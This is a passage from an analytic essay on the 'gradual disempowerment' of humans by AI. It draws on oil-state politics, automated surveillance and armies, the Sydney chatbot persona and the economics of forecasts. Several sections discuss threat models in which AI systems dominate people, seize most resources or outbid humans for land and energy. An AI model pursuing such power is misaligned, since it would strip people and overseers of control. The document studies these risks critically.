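Ross also looked for the reasons oil harms democracy. Governments that raised more of their revenue from ordinary taxes tended to become more democratic, as Luciani's argument implies, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Neither factor, as the study measured it, explains most of the harm.

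Oil countries might also differ from others in ways the study did not measure. When Ross addressed this by comparing each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a larger challenge in 2011. Using data going back to 1800, they also compared each country with itself over time and found no evidence that oil or minerals held back democracy. They looked closely at 53 countries that relied on such resources and concluded that at most eight might have suffered politically.

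Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the theory could not be tested on most of those two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced even $100 of oil per person per year, and until the 1970s a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Then governments across the developing world seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

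Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without it became democracies at more than twice the rate of countries with it. When they counted only countries producing over $500 of oil per person as oil producers, the others were five times as likely to become democracies. Oil still had a strong effect after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time. Many of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had progressed much further.

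Oil does not have this effect everywhere. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without. But there is good evidence that oil money has helped many dictators stay in power since about 1980.

Research on oil and democracy is a poor guide to what would happen in Canada or Japan if AI companies came to pay most of the taxes. Most of it is about why dictatorships survive, not why democracies fail. Ross's model predicts little harm in rich countries, and Norway, which has a lot of oil, is still a democracy.

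It also matters who gets the profits. There is no strong evidence that oil held back democracy during the period when foreign companies kept most of the profits from it. If AI companies kept their profits, governments would still depend largely on workers' taxes, and the main danger would be that the companies could buy influence. The rentier problem begins when the state takes the profits, as it would under most plans for sharing the wealth from AI.

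### Would revenue, police and soldiers be enough?

An oil industry employs few people, so a government funded by oil can do without its citizens' taxes while most of them still work. Armies are also small, with military personnel averaging less than 2 per cent of the labour force in Ross's data. A government could therefore automate both its main source of income and its armed forces while more than nine-tenths of its workers kept their jobs.

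Surveillance used to take many more people. In 1989, the East German secret police employed about 90,000 staff and used nearly 200,000 informers to watch a population of 16 million. Software can read messages and sort photographs without robots, so surveillance is among the easiest parts of a police state to automate. In November 1989, border officers in Berlin faced a growing crowd and opened a crossing in the Wall without orders, which software would be unlikely to do.

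People who still had jobs could go on strike, but a government that read every message could arrest the organisers first. Governments can even force people to do highly skilled work. Stalin's police had the engineer Andrei Tupolev design aircraft in prison. However, force is an inefficient way to run a country. Kulveit and colleagues note that even collecting taxes and keeping order rely mainly on voluntary compliance, and a resentful electrician can do a bad job in ways that cameras won't reveal.

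A dictatorship that automated its sources of revenue and its army and police would probably be much harder to overthrow, even if people still did most of the work. We cannot confirm this from oil states, because their soldiers and police are human. In a democracy, the same machines would make it possible for the government to ignore voters, but elections could still remove it until somebody decided to use the machines, so the danger is closer to a coup than to a gradual decline.

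### Media without unemployment

AI can shape culture without putting anyone out of work. An algorithm can choose what a nurse watches after a shift, and an AI companion competes mainly with friends and partners rather than paid workers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition in which ideas and customs spread if people copy them. The results have been tolerable because useful ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, help the people who adopt them and so tend to spread, while ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear when that community loses out to its rivals.

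AI can already interfere with the spread of useful ideas. One example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on text that included this coverage. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it, and not because it was useful to people.

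Cheap AI writing might also help people defend human influence. In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter recalled that the French court read Voltaire, who attacked its privileges, because nobody who flattered it was as witty. If a small budget can soon buy writing as entertaining as any reader could want, a group defending human influence could compete with much richer opponents. This would work only if the companies that choose what people see were willing to show them that writing.

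The protection against ruinous ideas is harder to remove. A belief that persuaded most people to stop working or raising children would weaken any company or country that needed workers, and its rivals would gain. The belief could outlast the people it ruined only if machines kept the factories running and kept spreading it. People can lose some control over their culture at any level of automation, but the limit on how badly that culture can harm them disappears only near full replacement.

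### How low is the floor?

The most serious claims in gradual-disempowerment research depend on that limit disappearing from the economy and the state as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past regimes collapsed when they failed to meet basic needs. If some human work were always essential, regimes that failed to meet those needs would still collapse.

Being needed has often given people little protection. Planters in eighteenth-century Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, needed enslaved people for almost everything, yet worked many of them to death because they could buy others. China's government stayed in power through a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Need protects a group only if its members are expensive to replace. AI could make most workers cheap to replace long before it could replace all of them, and employers and governments could then treat people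 much worse while still needing some of them.

Disempowerment would be less likely to be permanent, because people who did essential work could strike, and a government that killed them all would harm itself. They could also rebel, as the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue did in 1791 before winning independence in 1804. But an automated army might be able to hold them down indefinitely, so automating force alone may be enough to make disempowerment permanent. Nobody knows, because no government has ever had such an army.

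Gradual disempowerment is much less likely to end in human extinction if AI never replaces all human work. In the extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, companies stop producing what people need, and industry continues without people. That would require machines that could do everything from mining to repairs. If industry still needed electricians, it would have to keep them alive, along with the people who fed and trained them, so replacing workers would not by itself kill everyone. But industry would have no economic reason to keep everyone alive, and an economy that needed only ten million people could leave billions in poverty or worse.

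### Three kinds of disempowerment

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that "disempowerment" can mean:

- **Domination:** someone else has illegitimate power over what people do.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

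Bales, a philosopher, writes about AI systems that seize power and treats a gradual loss of influence as a separate problem. The distinctions are still useful here because the three kinds require AI to replace different amounts of human work.

An AI system may have the most reason to dominate people when it can replace only some of their work. It has to be strong enough to control them, but if it were far stronger, it would gain little from their labour and have little to fear from their resistance. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". The same reasoning applies to a dictator with an automated police force, who has more reason to control workers while the country still needs them. But force is not always the best way to get people's labour. Bales points out that countries often gain more from trade than from war, and AI systems might too.

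Large-scale incapacitation and disenfranchisement require much stronger assumptions, namely that some AI systems would pursue vast, long-term goals and be able to take most of the world's resources to achieve them. Bales considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. Disenfranchised people could even live comfortably. In one of Bales's examples, they keep most of Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy.

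Bales sets aside the possibility closest to gradual disempowerment, in which many AI systems with modest aims each take a little until almost nothing is left. No single system would have to be very powerful. But if the systems had to buy what they took, they would need to earn nearly all the income to outbid people for nearly everything. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, that would again mean doing almost all the work.

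### Misaligned AI or powerful people?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that gradual disempowerment is a separate risk because he finds it most convincing when it involves either misaligned AI, which doesn't do what people want, or power concentration.

Davidson expects the people who own the machines to keep their power, even if inequality becomes extreme. They could have AI invest their money, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

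Jan Kulveit posted a reply that he called "very rough". Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen with aligned AI if the word means that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that disempowerment depends on misalignment if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought.

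Kulveit also doubts that owners and rulers would stay in charge. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a say in the taxes and could spend the money, but today's king can do neither. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution in the same way, whoever officially heads it. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament had to fight and execute Charles I, and later drove out James II. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals.

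If people always do some essential work, Davidson's view becomes more plausible. Some people would own the machines and others could stop them, so it is hard to see how nobody would have power. Rulers of oil states have kept plenty of power while their citizens had little. The remaining concern is mostly the concentration of power, which older critics of capitalism described at length.

Kulveit's point about institutions doesn't depend on AI replacing all human work either, but it is also old. The sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920, wrote that politicians are amateurs compared with their own expert officials.

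If AI replaces only some human work, ordinary people would also be safer than in Davidson's fully automated world, because many could still work for a living. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a wage, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

### Acting without the forecast

Some writers recommend action without expecting AI to replace all human work. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, suggested in 2024 that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through a "gradual accumulation" of smaller harms. Manipulation, insecure software and economic disruption would each weaken society a little, until a shock it could once have survived caused irreversible collapse.

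An invented example shows why small harms could matter so much. Suppose a society can withstand any shock smaller than size 10, and that the chance of a shock of size *x* or larger in any year is

2^(−*x*).

The chance of collapse is then about 0.1 per cent a year. If AI weakens the society slightly, so that a shock of size 9 is enough, the chance is only 0.2 per cent. But if five such harms add up, a shock of size 5 is enough, and the chance is about 3 per cent a year, or roughly 60 per cent over thirty years. A regulator who looked at each harm alone would miss most of the danger. However, the example leaves out the repairs people make after a shock, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis holds only if damage builds up faster than they can fix it.

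The American sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar argument about technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984). After studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he concluded that small failures will sometimes combine into disasters in any system whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to respond. He wanted some of these systems redesigned and others, including nuclear power, abandoned. Someone who accepted Kasirzadeh's hypothesis could apply the same advice to an electricity grid or a stock market run by AI.

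Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to stay in control and much of human work to consist of supervising AI. In a follow-up that September, they explained that "normal" did not mean small or predictable. AI's abilities have since grown faster than the comparison with electricity might suggest, but the argument rests mainly on slow adoption, which the employment figures so far support.

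They still worry about inequality, mass surveillance, concentrated power and damage to democracy. They mainly recommend resilience, which includes protecting the free press and fair labour markets, collecting reports of accidents and improving defences against misuse. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed.

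Polanyi could have supported most of this programme. Narayanan and Kapoor can rely on courts, unions and newspapers because they expect people to keep running them and to keep mattering to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues want institutions that would still serve people when neither is true. If the forecast of how much human work AI will replace is wrong, they would be designing for a situation that never arises, and the money would be better spent on strengthening existing institutions.

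The two sides also disagree about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, AI is less dangerous to culture at every level of automation. Researchers can test their prediction now, without waiting to see how many jobs disappear.

### One system or three?

Kulveit and colleagues might still offer something new by treating the economy, the state and culture as a single system. They argue that influence passes between the three whether or not it helps people. The tobacco industry, for instance, used its money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

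Older writers knew this too. The Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci wrote in the 1930s about how a ruling class uses schools, newspapers and churches to win consent for its power. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills described how business executives, politicians and generals shared interests and moved between one another's fields.

The newer suggestion is that one cause could weaken several protections together. Suppose strikes, elections and a free press each have a 20 per cent chance of failing this century. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.8 per cent. If half of each risk comes from a single cause that would make all three fail, the chance is about 10 per cent. Marxists would say that capital is already such a cause. AI might be another, because it could reduce the need for workers who might strike, obedient officials and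 human journalists in the same few years, even if millions of other people were still indispensable.

This reasoning goes back to the sixteenth century, when the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant would fall if people stopped serving him. In the 1970s, the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of non-violent resistance on the same idea. Both assumed that rulers would always need many people to cooperate, so neither had much reason to measure how many a ruler could do without.

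Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track, among other things, the role of AI in the police, the armed forces and the courts. An auditor could also estimate how long each function of the state would keep running if its human staff refused to work. A treasury funded by oil and guarded by machines might last for years. These measures would be useful now, and would remain so even if people went on doing most of the world's work. Older social theory offers nothing quite like them, so they are a narrow counterexample to the strong claim that, without the forecasts, the research only restates older ideas.

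## Can urgency built on forecasts defeat itself?

A forecast about society can change what people do and therefore whether it comes true. If they hear that software will soon read X-rays, a student may choose another career, and a union may bargain for protection while hospitals still need its members. Forecasts that AI will replace people could make disempowerment more or less likely, depending on how people respond.

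### A society that doesn't fight back

Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines two scenarios, *Gradual Disempowerment* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of small harms that accumulate. He grants that their technological determinism, which treats technology as the driver of social change, has its uses, such as identifying physical limits on what AI can do. But he thinks it tempts forecasters to extend present trends as if nobody would react to them. His argument has four main steps:

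1. Both scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, but neither has the kind that slows a process down, as a thermostat does when a room gets too hot.
2. Conflict could slow the process. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s.
3. The United States, the European Union and China have different laws and institutions, so AI will spread through them at different speeds. A single "global and permanent" loss of influence is therefore less likely.
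4. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so resistance can start before the technology arrives.

The fourth step leads to what Jedlička calls a "social singularity", an upheaval that people cause because they expect very advanced AI. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

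The critique is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the danger and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. They also propose remedies, which would be pointless if they thought nobody could resist. But Jedlička is right that they say little about open conflict, beyond suggesting that AI would help the authorities contain a revolt.

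It's unclear from history how much resistance would achieve. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers, known as Luddites, and the machines stayed. The farm labourers had more success. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power, and that society might follow the gradual scenario for years before any unrest. He makes a good case for considering more possible futures, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

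His fourth step matters most for the value of forecasts. In Polanyi's double movement, people mostly resisted harms they could already feel. Waiting that long may be too late if AI takes away their leverage first. A believable forecast could lead people to resist earlier, while employers and governments still need them.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it doesn't keep enough cash to pay everyone at once.

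Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process of this kind, called "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect machines to take over a task, workers have less reason to learn it and firms have less reason to teach it. Firms invest in AI instead. Skilled people become scarcer while the machines improve, so replacement becomes more likely.

Suppose a course costs a student $60,000, including lost wages, and raises their pay by $10,000 a year. Over a 20-year career, that adds up to $200,000 in extra pay. If the student expects machines to take over the job after five years, they expect only $50,000 in extra pay, so the course isn't worth taking. A forecast of early automation can therefore reduce people's leverage by discouraging them from training, even if the forecast is wrong and AI doesn't improve.

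In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would probably be better at the job within five years. Training programmes mostly ignored the advice, and many countries are now short of radiologists. If the programmes had followed it, the shortage would have been much worse, and hospitals would have had more reason to rely on whatever software they could buy.

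The cycle can also correct itself. When fewer people train for a job, those who do can charge more, which attracts others. But the higher pay also gives employers more reason to automate. A radiologist takes about a decade to train, so new recruits may arrive too late to prevent automation.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also defeat itself. Merton pointed out in 1936 that Marx had predicted growing misery for workers, and that socialists who spread this prediction helped persuade workers to organise. Their unions then slowed the trend.

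The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 is a small example involving AI. When the Writers Guild of America went on strike that May, software had replaced few if any of its members, and their demands about AI were mainly a response to what it might soon do. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to treat AI as a writer or force writers to use it. But the agreement lasted only three years, so the writers would need enough leverage to defend it again in 2026. The employees who asked for tools to pace AI development in July 2026 are attempting something similar on a much larger scale.

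These reactions make it hard to say what an accurate forecast would be. Let *p* be the chance of disempowerment that people believe, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual chance after they have acted on that belief. A forecast that everyone believes is accurate only if

*f*(*p*) = *p*.

Suppose people respond to warnings by resisting, so that the chance of disempowerment is *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p* when everyone believes it is *p*. If nobody believes there is any danger, the chance is 80 per cent. If a researcher publishes that figure and convinces everyone, the chance falls to 32 per cent, and the researcher will probably look like an alarmist. The only forecast that remains accurate when everyone believes it is 50 per cent. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast is possible in cases like this if people's reactions vary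 continuously with the forecast.

Now suppose that warnings discourage people from training and organising, and that *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Publishing the 80 per cent figure would then raise the chance from 20 to 68 per cent. The same announcement can therefore protect people or harm them, and there is little evidence about how people would react to a warning of gradual disempowerment.

### Declaring an emergency

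Even people who take a warning seriously may respond by giving too much power to whoever promises to protect them. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), describes how this happens.

In the theory, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains it, someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something valuable, such as a state, and asks for measures that normal political rules would not allow. If the relevant audience agrees, the issue moves beyond ordinary debate. The threat may be real, but its size doesn't determine how people treat it. Traffic accidents kill far more people than terrorism each year, yet governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance.

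Eroukhmanoff (2018), in *Securitisation Theory*, adds that such speakers usually describe a point of no return. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, for example, President François Hollande said that France was at war and declared a state of emergency, which lasted almost two years. Within weeks, the authorities had used it to put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest.

A warning about gradual disempowerment could work in the same way, since it describes a threat to humanity and a point after which people can't recover. A government might respond by secretly taking over AI companies or restricting strikes by data-centre workers. Either measure would reduce the human influence the warning was meant to protect.

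Kulveit and colleagues do not ask for anything like this. Most of their remedies, such as more representative democracy, depend on ordinary politics and would take years. Some critics of securitisation theory want governments to treat climate change as an emergency because normal politics is too slow. That argument works better for measures a government can take quickly, such as closing power stations, than for a constitutional reform that needs public agreement.

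Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish the language of threats from the language of risks. They analysed 25 American documents and statements about AI from government, technical organisations and the press. In passages about adversaries, they found militarisation 18 times and regulation once, compared with 27 and 66 times in passages about risk. Agencies that regulate may prefer to talk about risk, so the counts don't show that word choice changes policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend managing AI's risks through conventional policymaking, which would also give citizens more say.

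Alarming words don't always lead to emergency measures either. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht points out that President Trump could have presented Stargate, a $500 billion computing project for OpenAI, as a matter of national security, but talked mostly about civilian uses.

### Does the future crowd out the present?

Other critics say that talk of existential risk distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* notes that American and European official documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was warning of extinction. Politicians had started talking about a new risk, but that doesn't show they had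 dropped older concerns. The following year, the European Union adopted an AI law that deals largely with existing uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how serious they would be.

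The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of catastrophe headlines |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 |
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12, not significant after correction |
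| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42, just short of significance after correction |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the positive results that researchers get by chance when they test many hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 is the only result here that supports the critics, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

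These experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget present harms. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because although a person can worry about two things at once, a parliament that spends a month on one bill has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also notes that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention are still unsettled.

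Critics also suspect that warnings about existential risk help AI companies. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast these companies with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped invent risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a one in 10,000 risk of death each year, roughly that of everyday life. He thought experts should measure the risks and leave society to decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations now make that decision themselves, citing existential risks and an arms race with China to justify weaker standards for military AI.

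That justification seems to depend mostly on the arms race. A belief that AI could kill everyone is normally a reason for stricter standards, and it supports weaker ones only when combined with the claim that a rival will otherwise build the technology first. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether existential warnings caused the surge of investment in AI. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. But it accepts that executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves.

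Gradual-disempowerment research is harder to accuse of distracting from present problems than most work on AI catastrophe, because wages, surveillance and concentrated wealth are already concerns. But it is easier to accuse of helping AI companies, because investors who believe that machines will soon do every job will pay more for shares in the companies that make them.

### Can people refuse?

Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who argues that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. But Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in academic work published in 2015 that military and economic competition limits what societies can choose. Each group may be free to reject a useful technology, but a group that adopts it gains an advantage, and the others must then adopt it too or lose resources to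 that group.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe used the example of Japan, whose rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe said the technology was eventually forgotten, though historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms. The sea protected the country for about two centuries, until the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 with steamships and heavy cannon and promised to return with more. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to copy Western industry and weapons.

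The example supports Jedlička too. No foreign power had conquered Japan when the upheaval began, but many Japanese expected foreign domination because they had seen Western powers defeat China. They rebuilt their state partly to prevent it. Competition forced them to respond, but they did so early enough to stay independent because they saw the threat coming.

Competition also puts less pressure on competitors when one rule binds them all. The screenwriters' agreement covered the major studios together, so none could undercut the others by breaking it. A national law can do the same for hospitals, which mostly compete with other hospitals in the same country. It does much less for armies or software exporters, whose rivals are abroad. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who resist replacement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not", but how soon this happens depends on whether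 anyone can displace them.

Some critics object that treating human-level AI as inevitable discourages citizens from imagining alternatives. Dafoe replies that reformers need a realistic picture of what they can change, so that they put their effort where it will have lasting effects. That is sound advice, but people who say that competition leaves no choice can also use it to excuse their own part in the AI race.

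### What silence costs

If warnings can backfire, researchers might be tempted to keep credible forecasts to themselves. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday", argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Let *p* be the chance that a forecast is right, *H* the harm that acting on it would prevent and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile if

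*pH* > *C*.

If acting costs $1 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm, it is worthwhile even if the forecast has only a 0.2 per cent chance of being right. But the same reasoning can justify almost anything if someone imagines a large enough disaster. This reasoning is safer for cheap measures than for emergency powers, whose harms are hard to foresee.

The forecasts would still circulate if researchers stayed silent about them. AI companies would still tell investors what their products will be able to do. Students would still hear those predictions when choosing a career, but they would be less likely to hear from anyone who wanted them to keep their bargaining power.

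### Preparing for the forecast to fail

False alarms can be dangerous. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that, after allowing for other differences, tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States with more false warnings. People hear tornado warnings much more often than forecasts about AI, so the effect may not apply to AI forecasts. Still, if a researcher says that people will lose control by 2030 and they don't, people may pay less attention to that researcher's later warnings.

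A researcher can reduce that risk by saying what will happen if nobody acts, and what evidence would show that the forecast was wrong. Otherwise, people can't tell a successful warning from a mistaken one. Before the year 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting the way computers stored dates, and very little went wrong. Italy did much less and also had few problems, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. Comparing places that act on a warning about AI with places that don't can similarly help show whether the action was needed.

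It also matters what the warning tells people to do. The 1964 memorandum's income floor was still worth considering after its forecast had failed, but its advice to give up on full employment was not. Advice about AI varies in the same way:

| Advice | If replacement comes early | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training radiologists | Students avoid wasted years, but hospitals lose the ability to check the software | Patients wait for scans |
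| Publish how many official decisions software makes | Citizens can see their influence falling | Citizens still learn how their government works |
| Give ministers permanent emergency powers over AI | They may act faster, with less to restrain them | They keep powers that nobody needs |
| Give ministers powers that lapse after two years | Parliament can renew them | The powers end |

The second and fourth pieces of advice do little damage if the forecast is wrong. An expiry date protects people only while parliament is willing to let the powers lapse, so it works better when adopted early.

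Legislators can also tie a measure to an event instead of a date. A law might require a ministry to keep more human staff once software makes half of its decisions, whether that happens in 2028 or 2058. Such a law wouldn't depend on a correct timetable, but legislators would have to choose the right event. Unemployment would be a poor choice, because a government might stop needing its citizens while most of them still had jobs. A better trigger would be an auditor's estimate of how long the ministry could run without its staff.
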